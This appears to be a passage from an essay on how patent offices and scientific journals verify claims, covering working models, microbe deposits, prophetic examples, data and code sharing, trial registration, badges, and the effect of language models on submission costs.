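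### Newman's energy machine

The US patent office can still ask for a model, and does so mainly for perpetual-motion machines, which are supposed to produce more energy than they consume. A specification can't show whether such a machine works, because the machine is as easy to draw as an ordinary motor. A skilled reader may build exactly what the drawing shows and find that it produces no extra energy.

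The inventor Joseph Newman applied for a patent in 1980 on a motor whose output he said exceeded its input. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the patent office's appeal board accepted that a skilled worker could build the motor but called the claimed output impossible. Newman sued after the board held that when an invention contradicts known scientific principles, the examiner need only point this out, and the applicant must then prove that it works.

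In 1984 a new examiner ordered Newman to send working models to the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, but he refused. The court then ordered him to hand over a machine, which he did in January 1986 after failing to stop the tests on appeal. He came to the laboratory in February, connected 116 nine-volt batteries and started the machine. When the physicist in charge, Robert Hebner, asked where to measure the output, Newman's lawyer advised him not to answer.

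The laboratory published its test plan in March, and Newman raised no objection. His lawyers had insisted that he be allowed to send observers, but he never sent any. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), who wrote the laboratory's report, measured the power coming from the batteries and the power delivered by the machine's coil, using two instruments at once as a check. In 77 measurements, the output was between 27% and 77% of the input.

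Newman's side later complained that the laboratory had grounded the machine and filtered out bursts of high-frequency current, which might have been recharging the batteries. But the filter reduced the measured input by 3%, which made the machine look slightly more efficient than it was. Newman could also have raised this in March, when the laboratory could still change its plan.

Three witnesses, including a physicist with a doctorate, testified for Newman that they had seen exhausted batteries recover after running the machine. Two had invested in the invention, but the court did not dismiss them as incredible. It found that their evidence showed, at best, that the machine made batteries last longer, which was not what Newman wanted to patent. Like Boyle's witnesses, they could have accurately reported what they saw and still been wrong about the cause.

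The court ruled against Newman and inferred from his behaviour that he had known the results would be bad. Fear of theft might explain why an honest inventor would refuse to hand over a machine, but not why Newman wouldn't say where to measure the output of a machine the laboratory already had.

### Living samples

Suppose a researcher finds a soil bacterium that makes a new antibiotic. She can describe its shape, the food it needs and the field where she found it, but someone who digs in the same field may never find that strain. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Summary of the Budapest Treaty* explains that a written description can't disclose such an invention, so the inventor must deposit a sample with a specialised institution.

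In 1970 an American appeals court accepted this solution in *In re Argoudelis*, a case about antibiotics made by a soil microbe. The inventors had deposited the microbe in a government collection, which would release samples to the public once the patent was granted. A deposit avoids most of the problems that patent models had. It takes up little space, and a recipient can grow more of the microbe and test whether it makes the antibiotic. The deposit doesn't prove this on its own. Someone still has to do the test, just as someone still has to examine the data that journals require authors to deposit.

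An inventor who wanted patents in ten countries might once have needed ten deposits of the same microbe. Under the Budapest Treaty, signed in April 1977, one deposit can serve for all member countries. Article 3, printed in BELSPO's *Budapest Treaty Full Text*, says that every member country that allows or requires deposits for patents must accept one made at any recognised international depositary. The country must also accept the depositary's statement of the deposit date and of whether a sample it supplies comes from the deposited microbe, so the inventor doesn't have to prove these facts again in each country. Countries can still set their own rules on what can be patented.

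### Experiments nobody has run

American patent law is much less demanding about experiments. An applicant may include a *prophetic example*, which describes an experiment that nobody has run and the results the applicant expects. American courts had long accepted something similar for machines. In 1841 one held that an inventor who described a machine well enough for others to make and use it had, in law, put the invention into practice.

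*Freilich on Prophetic Examples* (Freilich 2019) reports that 17% of the experiments in two million American chemistry and biology patents and applications were prophetic, meaning that the applicants had not run them. Janet Freilich, a law professor, identified them by verb tense, according to Fordham Law School's *Fictitious Data, Real Patents*. The patent office requires applicants to use the past tense for experiments they have run and the present or future tense for those they haven't. "The mixture was heated and yielded 80%" reports a result, while "the mixture is heated and yields 80%" may be a guess. The count misses any imaginary experiments that applicants described in the past tense, in breach of this rule.

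The main argument for allowing prophetic examples is that inventors need to file early. A small company may need a patent before investors will pay for the experiments, and if it has to wait to file, a larger rival could finish them first. Early filing can also bring the idea to the public sooner. Specialists also may not need another experiment to believe that a reaction a chemist has tested with one solvent will work with a similar one.

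Freilich argues that these reasons for early filing don't fit prophetic examples well, and that such examples may encourage weaker patents. An applicant can file early and say which parts are predictions. The law doesn't require the applicant to run the predicted experiments later, or to correct the patent if they fail.

Readers who don't know the grammatical rule can't tell predictions from results. Suppose 83 of 100 examples are real and 17 are prophetic, and that 70% of the real ones and 40% of the prophetic ones would work if someone tried them. A reader who can't tell them apart should give each one about a 65% chance of working, which is a little too low for the real ones and far too high for the prophetic ones. Written Description's *Freilich & Ouellette* (2019) describes a proposal by Freilich and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette to label prophetic examples clearly. Labeling would take applicants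 almost no effort and would not stop them from filing early.

The European Patent Office also accepts hypothetical examples in principle. Inf'OGM, a French publication on genetically modified organisms, describes a patent on producing antibodies that relied on a single hypothetical example. When opponents challenged the patent, its owner couldn't show that the example was enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention, so the office revoked the patent.

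### Claims that go beyond the examples

Even real experiments may support only a small part of what a patent claims. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered two patents on antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and blocking its effect. Amgen had disclosed the exact composition of 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that attached to certain parts of the protein and blocked it, potentially millions.

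Amgen argued that its patents explained how to find the others, because scientists could generate many antibodies and test each one, or alter parts of a known antibody and test the result. The court ruled unanimously that these methods left scientists to find the antibodies by trial and error. It held that "the more one claims, the more one must enable," though a specification may leave a reasonable amount of experimenting to the reader.

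The court relied partly on an 1895 case about electric lamps. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a filament of carbonised paper, but they claimed all carbonised fibrous or textile materials. Thomas Edison's team tested thousands of plant materials before choosing bamboo. The lamp Sawyer and Man had built gave Edison almost no help in finding a better material.

Amgen needed either to identify a feature that the working antibodies shared, so that readers could recognise or make others, or to claim fewer antibodies. Demanding more artefacts would not have solved the problem, because a vial of each of the 26 antibodies would have proved that those 26 existed but given readers no more information about the rest. IPWatchdog's *Changes to AI Patent Practice in View of the USPTO’s Recent Actions* (2024) reports that the patent office issued guidance to its examiners on how to apply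 the decision.

AI can now propose many molecules that nobody has made, but recent American rules on AI deal mainly with who counts as the inventor. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (November 2025) treats AI systems as tools and requires inventors to be human. AIPPI's *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI assisted inventions* notes that the guidance sets no standard for how much an applicant must disclose. An untested molecule suggested by AI therefore seems subject to the same disclosure rules as one suggested by a chemist, including the limit in *Amgen*.

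Courts may add further requirements. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) notes that the inventorship guidance binds examiners but not judges. The law firm Manatt expects challengers to argue that inventors did not understand what an AI system had produced or failed to describe it adequately (*Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance*).

### When to ask for more than words

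A patent office can judge every application on its text, demand a working model from everyone, or demand one only when an examiner has doubts. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications, and 100 of the inventions don't work. Examiners who read only the text doubt 80 of those 100 and 200 of the 9,900 that work. Building a model costs $5,000 and always shows whether the invention works, but 5% of the inventors whose inventions work can't afford one and would drop their applications if asked for it. The 100 inventors whose inventions don't work all believe in them and would pay.

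| Policy | Useless inventions patented | Working inventions lost | Applicants' spending on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every doubtful application | 20 | 200 | Nothing |
| Demand a model from everyone | 0 | 495 | $47.5 million |
| Demand a model only when in doubt | 20 | 10 | $1.35 million |

On these figures, asking for a model only in cases of doubt is clearly better than rejecting every doubtful application. Demanding a model from everyone would keep out another 20 useless inventions, but it would also keep out 485 more working ones and cost about $46 million. Such a demand could be worthwhile if a useless invention might kill someone, but a patent office is probably the wrong body to test for safety, since a patent doesn't give permission to sell a drug, for example.

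The third policy works only if examiners can tell from the text which inventions to doubt. They can recognise a perpetual-motion machine, but even an honest description of a newly discovered soil bacterium won't let others obtain it. The office should therefore ask for a deposit whenever an invention depends on a microbe that others can't get. For a chemical process, it could accept a prediction if the applicant labels it as one, and ask for results when specialists have reason to doubt it.

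Examiners may also doubt a good invention because it is unfamiliar or because its inventor is unknown. A patent office can limit this by publishing in advance what will lead it to ask for a model, such as a claim that a machine produces more energy than it consumes. Before anyone switches the model on, the office and the applicant can also agree on how to test it.

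## Deciding what a journal should require besides the paper

A paper is mostly its authors' own account of work that nobody else watched. A journal editor can also require the data, the code that produced the results, or a plan that the authors wrote before they began. Similarly, a patent office can ask for a sample of a microbe when a written description isn't enough. Each of the editor's requirements lets readers check something they would otherwise have to take on trust, but it also takes up honest authors' time.

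### Accession numbers

Molecular biologists were among the first to make data a condition of publication. In the early 1980s GenBank in the United States and a sister database in Europe began collecting DNA sequences, and their staff copied many of them out of journals. Laboratories soon produced sequences faster than the staff could type, so from the late 1980s journals began telling authors to submit their own sequences to a database and to print the *accession number*, the label the database gives each entry. Journals made similar demands of scientists who determined the three-dimensional structures of proteins, though for some years authors could keep the coordinates private for up to a year after publication.

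An editor who can't judge a sequence can still look up its accession number in seconds. *Supporting FAIR Practices In Scholarly Publishing with the Editorial Reference Handbook* also points out that authors are highly motivated to comply with a journal's data policy when they encounter it, since they want the journal to publish their paper. In *Codifying Collegiality*, a survey of life scientists, 90% said they always deposited data in an outside repository when a journal required it. People tend to overstate how well they follow rules, but the true figure would have to be far lower to match the compliance journals get when they ask only for a promise.

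### Data "available on request"

Many journals ask only for a statement saying where the data are, and authors often write that they will supply them on request. This promise is easy to make, but keeping it takes work, and the journal has little power to enforce it once the paper is published.

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested whether researchers keep their promises to share data, using articles from 333 BioMed Central journals. Of the 3,556 articles published in January 2019, 3,416 had a data statement, most commonly offering the data on reasonable request. The team asked for the data behind 1,792 articles whose statements expressed a willingness to share. They received 254 replies, and 122 of the requests (6.8%) produced the data. They concluded that authors who promise to share are no more likely to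 do so than authors who make no statement, which would give the promise a likelihood ratio of 1.

Surgical journals had no more success. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* reports that researchers could get the data for 2 of 65 trials published before a leading editors' committee began asking for data statements, and for 2 of 65 published afterwards. Five of the later trials offered data by email, but the researchers couldn't reach any of the five teams. David Moher, who studies journals' practices, said in Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026) that journals should stop accepting such offers and confirm access to the data before they accept a paper.

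Access to the data can change what people conclude from a study. *The data transparency crisis in research* (Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher, 2026) cites a review of 37 published reanalyses of clinical trial data. In 13 of them, the interpretation differed from the original paper's. Researchers may prefer to reanalyse trials they already doubt, so the proportion would probably be lower across all trials.

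Their main example is less persuasive. For nearly two decades, combined analyses of published observational studies suggested that menopausal hormone therapy almost halved the risk of coronary heart disease. Then a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found that oestrogen combined with progestin increased the risk. Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues think access to the earlier datasets might have exposed the problem sooner. But women who chose the therapy may have differed from other women in ways nobody recorded, and depositing the data would not have revealed those differences.

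### Do authors with better evidence share more?

In 2005 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues asked psychologists for the data behind recently published papers. All the psychologists had signed a statement agreeing to share data for this purpose. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) followed up 49 of the papers, from two journals. The psychologists had supplied some data for 21 of them. For another 12, they had promised to send data later and still hadn't six years on.

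The papers whose authors withheld data had weaker evidence. Psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5% of the time. Results that only just qualified, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, made up 16.7% of the significant results in those papers and 9.1% in the others. Seven papers, all without shared data, described a result as significant when the statistics printed beside it showed that it wasn't.

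Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, repeated the comparison of errors on a larger set of papers from 2012:

| Authors who withheld their data | Papers with a serious error | Papers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wicherts and colleagues, 49 papers | 7 of 7 | 21 of 42 |
| Claesen and colleagues, 286 papers | 14 of 21 | 164 of 265 |

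In the first study, papers with a serious error were twice as likely as the rest to have their data withheld. In the second, data were withheld for 67% of papers with a serious error and 62% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. When Claesen and colleagues ran an automatic error checker on the first study's papers, the link between withheld data and errors also disappeared, partly because the first result depended on a handful of papers. They did not retest the finding about weak evidence, so that finding still depends on 49 papers.

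A refusal to share data is therefore poor evidence that a paper contains this kind of error. Too many authors have innocent reasons for not sharing. Some of those Wicherts contacted had lost their data, and many would first have had to write a codebook explaining what each column meant.

In *Esteemed Colleagues*, Spiegelman (2021) offers a theory of why openness could still be informative. Data make a paper easier to check, so an author who withholds them chooses to make checking harder.

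Suppose half of all results are strong and half are weak, and that authors can present weak results as strong. A reader who exposes an exaggeration earns recognition worth four days' work, and the author loses as much. Without the data, a check takes one day, so it is worthwhile only if at least one in four of the results that look strong is exaggerated. Authors can therefore exaggerate up to a third of the weak results before readers have reason to check. If open data reduce the check to 0.4 days, it is worthwhile when only one in ten is exaggerated, and authors can exaggerate only one weak result in nine before readers have reason to check.

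Authors who can choose whether to share their data behave much like the battery companies. When sharing takes no effort, every strong result comes with data, but when preparing the data takes work, some strong results come without it. Strong results in this example would still be nine times as likely as weak ones to come with open data.

Real readers probably have less reason to check than Spiegelman assumes. If the recognition for exposing an exaggeration were worth less than two days of work, a one-day check would never be worthwhile in this example, and authors could present every weak result as strong. A journal's data policy would work better if the journal also published critical reanalyses prominently.

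The largest recent comparison concerns *paper mills*, businesses that sell fabricated or worthless papers to authors who need publications. Vines, Kaube and colleagues published it in January 2026 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. They used software that flags articles resembling known paper-mill products. Among articles based on new data, authors had put the data online for 32% of unflagged articles, 19% of those with some resemblance and 15% of those with a strong resemblance.

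Three of the four authors run companies that supplied the measurements. Tim Vines founded DataSeer, which detected the shared data, Adam Day heads Clear Skies, which makes the paper-mill detector, and Ben Kaube co-founded Cassyni, which tracks research talks. These companies stand to gain if editors rely on such measures. A flag is also only a computer's estimate, and nobody investigated each article to confirm that it came from a mill.

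Taken at face value, the figures give shared data a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of a genuine article. About 3% of the articles from the publisher PLOS had a flag. That probability would fall to about 1.6% if the authors had shared new data and rise to about 3.6% if they hadn't. An editor could use this to decide which manuscripts to examine first, but rejecting a paper because of it would be very unfair. Part of the difference may also come from national habits of data sharing. Among articles whose corresponding author was based in China, 27% of unflagged articles and 17% of strongly flagged ones came with shared data, a smaller gap than in the whole sample.

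Research talks seemed to distinguish the groups better. Vines and colleagues found a matching conference talk or seminar for 2.8% of unflagged articles and 0.4% of flagged ones. They wrote that an editor who finds a talk can be almost certain that the article isn't from a mill. But they found only one talk among the flagged articles, so the roughly sevenfold difference is very uncertain. Failing to find a talk is almost no evidence that an article is from a mill, since they found none for 97% of the unflagged articles.

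### Registering a trial before it starts

When a clinical trial measures twenty outcomes, readers can't tell from the shared data which one the researchers originally meant to test. Researchers can show this by *registering* the trial, which means entering its design and main outcome in a public register before they enrol any patients. Registration commits them as a sealed note would, except that anyone can read it from the start. It also leaves a public record of trials that are never published in a journal.

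A 1997 law created the main American register of clinical trials, which opened in February 2000 (Zarin, Bergeris and colleagues, 2005, *ClinicalTrials.gov*). Researchers had little reason to use it until journals required registration. *The ICMJE and URM* reports that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in September 2004 that its members would refuse unregistered trials. A register qualified only if anyone could search it for free and a non-profit organisation ran it. Trials that began recruiting in July 2005 or later had to register before they enrolled anyone, and older ones had until 13 September 2005.

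Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The share of trials showing a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) before 2000 to 8% (2 of 25) from 2000 onwards, with the change coming at about the time the register opened. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

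The most telling evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose afterwards which result to emphasise, they could have reported success in almost half of these trials, close to the rate before 2000.

Other things changed besides registration. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug had less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons as an explanation, since about 60% of trials used placebos in both periods.

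Their tables suggest that many early trials measured something easier to improve than survival, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which may explain some of the change but can't explain most of it. Among trials whose main outcome was death or an illness such as a heart attack, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. Kaplan and Irvin don't say that registration caused the decline. Their data include no registered trials before 2000 and no unregistered ones after it, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the passage of time. The journals' rule didn't cause the decline, since it came five years later.

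Comparing trials from the same period avoids that difficulty and gives a much smaller effect. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) looked at 1,122 trials published in December 2012. Findings were positive in 52% of the registered trials and 61% of the unregistered ones. But the registered trials were also larger and more likely to involve several hospitals and to have industry funding. Researchers who register may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. After adjusting for several of these factors, Odutayo and colleagues still found registered trials 13% less likely to be positive.

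*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials that addressed the same medical question, which removes some of the differences between fields. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Both comparisons may understate what registration can do, because many trials were registered late. Of the 322 trials that Dechartres and colleagues examined, researchers had registered 225, but only 74 in advance. They registered 54 after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome, when they could have chosen which outcome to name after seeing the results. Late registration has become less common in at least one field. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials published in journals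 on digestive and liver diseases from 2017 to 2021, and found that researchers had registered 69% in advance and another 17% late. An editor can catch late registration by comparing the registration date with the trial's start date, and should also compare the outcome in the register with the one in the paper.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Psychologists and others have extended registration to ordinary experiments, where they call it *preregistration*. This commits authors to a plan, but they may still find it hard to publish a disappointing result. In a *Registered Report*, authors submit their question and methods for peer review before collecting data. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided that the authors follow it.

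This removes much of the conflict of interest described at the start. Authors who will be published either way have less to gain from a false positive, so readers can trust their word more. The referees can't excuse a weak method because of an exciting result, since they don't yet know the result.

Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

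Selection could account for part of this gap. An author who expects a clear success can publish it in the ordinary way, so guaranteed publication appeals more to those who are unsure. Many early Registered Reports also repeated other people's experiments, often because somebody doubted them, but leaving those out raises the success rate only to about half. The 96% would be suspicious even without the Registered Reports. If every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true, and every experiment had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, only 90% of papers would report success. So ordinary journals must have been publishing a biased selection of what psychologists tested, or authors must have been adjusting their hypotheses or analyses to fit the data.

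By contrast, 44% is believable. It is the rate we would expect if about half of the hypotheses in the Registered Reports were true and experiments confirmed 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones.

Registered Reports suit experiments that test a definite prediction. They would be a poor requirement for a palaeontologist who finds an unexpected fossil or a physician who notices an odd side effect, and researchers may be unable to wait for referees once an epidemic has begun. In these cases, authors can label the finding as unplanned and share the data.

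### Running the authors' code

A reader who has the data may still be unable to reproduce a paper's numbers, because the text rarely includes every choice made in the analysis. The code records those choices. The American Economic Association has had a data editor since 2019, whose team runs authors' code before the association's journals publish a paper. In 2026 Times Higher Education reported that The BMJ and PLOS Medicine had recently started requiring authors to share both data and code.

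In *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Miloš Fišar and colleagues (2024) compared how often articles in one business journal could be reproduced before and after it began requiring data and code in 2019. More than 700 volunteers tried to reproduce nearly 500 articles. Before the rule, 12% of articles came with data and code supplied voluntarily, and the volunteers could largely reproduce 55% of those, or about 7% of all articles published before the rule. Under the rule, they could largely reproduce 68% of all articles. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the volunteers couldn't get the data or lacked the right software or equipment. When they had everything they needed, they succeeded more than 95% of the time.

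A successful run shows that the numbers in the paper came from those data and that code, but not that the code is right. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reproduced over 85% of results from 110 papers in leading economics and political science journals, but found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Rerunning the code also won't reveal that somebody invented the data, or ran nine experiments and submitted only one.

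Checking every paper takes skilled staff, and Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that journals try it first in pilot studies. A journal that can't afford to check every paper could choose some at random after provisional acceptance. If it checks one in five, and a failure delays publication by 30 days, careless files delay a paper by six days on average. That may be enough reason for an author to spend an afternoon testing the code on a colleague's computer.

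### Badges

Some journals prefer to reward openness by printing a badge on papers whose authors have shared their data or materials or preregistered their plans. *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master’s Theses* notes that over 100 journals were using badges for data and materials in January 2026.

Badges for open practices owe much of their reputation to *Psychological Science*, which introduced them in 2014. Mallory Kidwell and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, found that the share of the journal's papers reporting open data rose from under 3% before the badges to 39% in the first half of 2015, while similar journals without badges changed little. But the journal introduced other reforms at the same time, and researchers who already favoured openness may have started sending their papers there.

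A randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open* separated the badge's effect from such influences. In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Anisa Rowhani-Farid, Adrian Aldcroft and Adrian Barnett (2020) offered a badge for sharing data on 80 papers and made no offer on another 80. Two papers in each group had shared data. With so few cases, a small benefit is still possible, but a rise to 39% would have meant about 31 papers in the badge group. A badge may still work in a field where colleagues notice it and the data are easy to release. Medical researchers often have patients' records to protect, and a badge doesn't make that easier.

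An open data badge also seems to be poor evidence that the rest of the paper is accurate. Claesen and colleagues describe earlier work by Michèle Nuijten and others, who compared papers with and without the badge in the same journal and found no convincing difference in statistical errors.

A badge shows only that the data are available, and only while somebody checks. Suppose 40 of every 100 papers have usable data and their authors all claim a badge. If the journal checks every claim, all the papers with badges have usable data. If it takes authors at their word, and 20 of the other 60 authors also claim a badge, the share falls to 67%. If everyone claims one, it falls to 40%, the same as for all papers, and a reader might as well ignore the badge. This can happen without anyone lying, since authors may upload a file without labels or leave a link that later breaks.

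Data statements have already become less useful in this way. When PLOS ONE began requiring them in 2014, it preferred that data go in a repository. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,593 papers from the next two years and found that only about 20% of the statements pointed to one. More often, authors wrote that the data were in the paper or its supplements, and it was unclear whether those data met the policy.

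### Optional signals and universal rules

A journal that makes everyone share data loses the information it could have got from seeing who volunteers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 papers are sound. If sharing is optional, 40% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones come with data. If it is compulsory, all of them do. Readers check one dataset in five, and a check always exposes an unsound paper:

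| | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with data | 280 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a paper with data is sound | 86% | 60% |
| Chance that a paper without data is sound | 50% | – |
| Unsound papers exposed | 8 | 80 |

The rule exposes ten times as many unsound papers, and some authors would probably not submit such papers. But if nobody checks the data, the rule exposes none, and readers lose a useful clue. A journal that doesn't plan to enforce a data rule or encourage anyone to use the data might do better to leave sharing optional.

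Rules can work when journals enforce them. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, studied the psychology journal *Cognition*, which made open data compulsory in 2015. The share of papers stating that their data were available rose from 25% to 78%. Among those papers, the share whose data looked complete and understandable rose from 22% to 62%.

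Spiegelman's model suggests that a rule would be unnecessary if preparing data took no effort, since everyone with a strong result would share anyway. In practice it takes a lot of effort, so a rule seems the better choice for most journals, at least for data that are safe to release. Authors can still distinguish themselves by doing more than the rule requires, such as sharing their code where only data are compulsory, or choosing a Registered Report where both are.

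A journal with little money could start with the requirements that are cheapest to verify. Before accepting a paper, its staff can open the repository link and confirm that a trial was registered before it enrolled its first patient. The journal could then rerun the code for a random sample of papers and publish the failure rate. Registered Reports are better as an option than as a requirement, because much good research doesn't begin with a prediction.

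### Sensitive data and poorer laboratories

Some authors have good reasons not to publish their data. Medical records can identify patients even without their names, and companies often lend data on condition that nobody else sees them. In the Management Science study, the volunteers were missing some or all of the data for 29% of the articles published under the rule. If a journal exempts such papers without asking questions, authors with something to hide will claim the same exemption.

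Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that authors who restrict access to their data justify the restriction and arrange *controlled access*, in which approved researchers can use the data under agreed conditions. A journal could require that someone other than the authors decide who gets access, and that the paper name this person. Its own data editor could also apply for access to check that the arrangement works. The code can usually be public even when the data aren't, and authors can supply a small invented dataset in the same format so that others can run it.

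Researchers can avoid many of these problems by planning early. In the surgical study, 5 of the 11 teams that replied but declined to share their data said they had no ethics approval to do so. Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest asking patients for permission on the original consent form, and cite evidence that many patients support sharing when there are safeguards. Researchers also commonly worry that rivals will publish from their data first. According to *Codifying Collegiality*, the US National Institutes of Health required researchers on large genetic studies to deposit their data promptly, but gave them 12 months in which nobody else could publish from the data.

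Poorer laboratories may have sound data but nobody to prepare them for sharing. Suppose that well-funded laboratories share data for 50% of their sound papers and 10% of their unsound ones, while poor laboratories do so for 20% and 4%. Shared data are then equally strong evidence of soundness in both cases, with a likelihood ratio of 5, but missing data are weaker evidence against a paper from a poor laboratory. If a reader starts out thinking a paper is 50% likely to be sound, finding no data should lower that to 36% for a well-funded laboratory and only to 45% for a poor one. Readers who judge missing data the same way for every laboratory will be too suspicious of the poor ones.

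A compulsory rule removes that unfairness but may keep the laboratory out of the journal. Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that rigid rules could exclude valuable evidence from some regions, and ask for flexible policies, training and access to suitable repositories. A journal or funder could also pay someone to prepare the files. In Spiegelman's model, this help makes the whole literature more reliable, because fewer authors with strong results keep their data closed just to avoid the work.

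## Keeping submissions informative when text is cheap to produce

Rules on data and code make authors do extra work. Journals have also relied on the work of writing the paper itself, though nobody intended it as a test. When a manuscript took weeks to write and format, authors had a reason not to send a weak one to a journal that would probably reject it, but language models can cut those weeks to hours.

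### What a submission has to cost

Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, worked out when authors will send only their good papers to the best journals. In their model, a scientist knows whether their paper is good or weak and chooses between a high-ranking and a low-ranking journal. Publication is worth B in the high-ranking journal and b in the low-ranking one. The high-ranking journal accepts good papers with probability P_h and weak ones with a lower probability, P_l. The low-ranking journal accepts everything, so an author can still get b after a rejection. Submitting to the high-ranking journal costs C in time or money, whether the paper is good or weak.

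An author who tries the high-ranking journal first gains an extra B − b if it accepts the paper, and pays C either way. Good papers go there and weak ones don't if

P_l(B − b) < C < P_h(B − b)

Suppose a paper is worth B = 10 to its author if the journal accepts it and b = 2 otherwise, and the journal accepts half of the good papers and a tenth of the weak ones. The expected gain from submitting is 0.5 × 8 = 4 for a good paper and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for a weak one, so a submission cost C between 0.8 and 4 deters weak submissions but not good ones. The cost is the same for everyone, unlike schooling in Spence's model, which cost weak workers more. It still separates the papers because weak ones are less likely to be accepted.

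Now suppose that writing a paper to the journal's standards costs 1.5. A language model could make the writing cheaper, make weak papers more convincing, or do both:

| | Weak paper's chance of acceptance | Costs that would separate | Actual cost | Papers sent to the high-ranking journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.8 to 4 | 1.5 | Good only |
| Cheaper writing | 0.1 | 0.8 to 4 | 0.3 | All |
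| More convincing writing | 0.4 | 3.2 to 4 | 1.5 | All |
| Both | 0.4 | 3.2 to 4 | 0.3 | All |

When writing costs only 0.3, an author with a weak paper gains 0.5 on average by submitting to the high-ranking journal, even though its referees are as discerning as before. When weak papers become more convincing, a cost between 3.2 and 4 would still deter authors from submitting them, but it would equal at least four-fifths of what an author with a good paper would otherwise gain on average.

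Tiokhin and colleagues concluded from this model that slow reviews and arbitrary formatting rules can be useful, because they discourage authors from sending weak papers to the best journals. They left open whether the benefit is worth the time. Formatting rules probably deter weak submissions less now than in 2021, since a language model can reformat a bibliography.

Easier writing would matter less if weak papers were still harder to write up than good ones. If a weak paper took three times as much effort to present convincingly, an effort of 0.3 for good papers would mean 0.9 for weak ones, just enough to deter people from submitting them. Language models probably remove most of that difference, because they write as fluently about a weak result as about a strong one.

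A journal could instead penalize authors whose papers it rejects. Tiokhin and colleagues mention the journal *Meta-Psychology*, which publishes its reviews even of rejected papers. Suppose that a rejection lowers the value of later publication by 1. After subtracting 0.3 for the effort of writing, an author who sends a weak paper to the high-ranking journal expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 1.6, less than the 2 available elsewhere. An author with a good paper expects 5.2 and still submits it there. The penalty falls mostly on weak papers, but half of the good ones are also rejected and penalized.

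Limiting each paper to one submission deters weak papers from the high-ranking journal even if submitting is free. A weak paper then earns 10 × 0.1 = 1 on average there and a certain 2 at the other journal, while a good paper averages 5 at the high-ranking one. But half of the good papers would never appear in a journal, though their authors could post them online. If better prose raised a weak paper's chance of acceptance at the high-ranking journal to 0.4, its author would expect 4 and submit it there. Penalising rejection would fail for the same reason, because both measures need referees who can still recognise a weak paper.

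### What has happened to polish

Good writing used to be weak evidence of careful research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether it still is, using 2.1 million preprints from arXiv and two similar archives for biology and the social sciences. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts probably written with AI, and scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its words and sentences. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

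Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among papers with signs of AI, they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the reversal, since their detector misses heavily edited text and early users of AI may have differed from other authors. But editors often can't tell the two kinds of paper apart, and when both are submitted, complex prose is poor evidence for or against a paper.

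Polished writing was never entirely fair evidence, because it partly reflects fluency in English. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43% and 89% more papers after they began using AI, depending on the archive. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was between 24% and 46%. The filter that journals have lost was therefore partly an obstacle to people who write in a second language.

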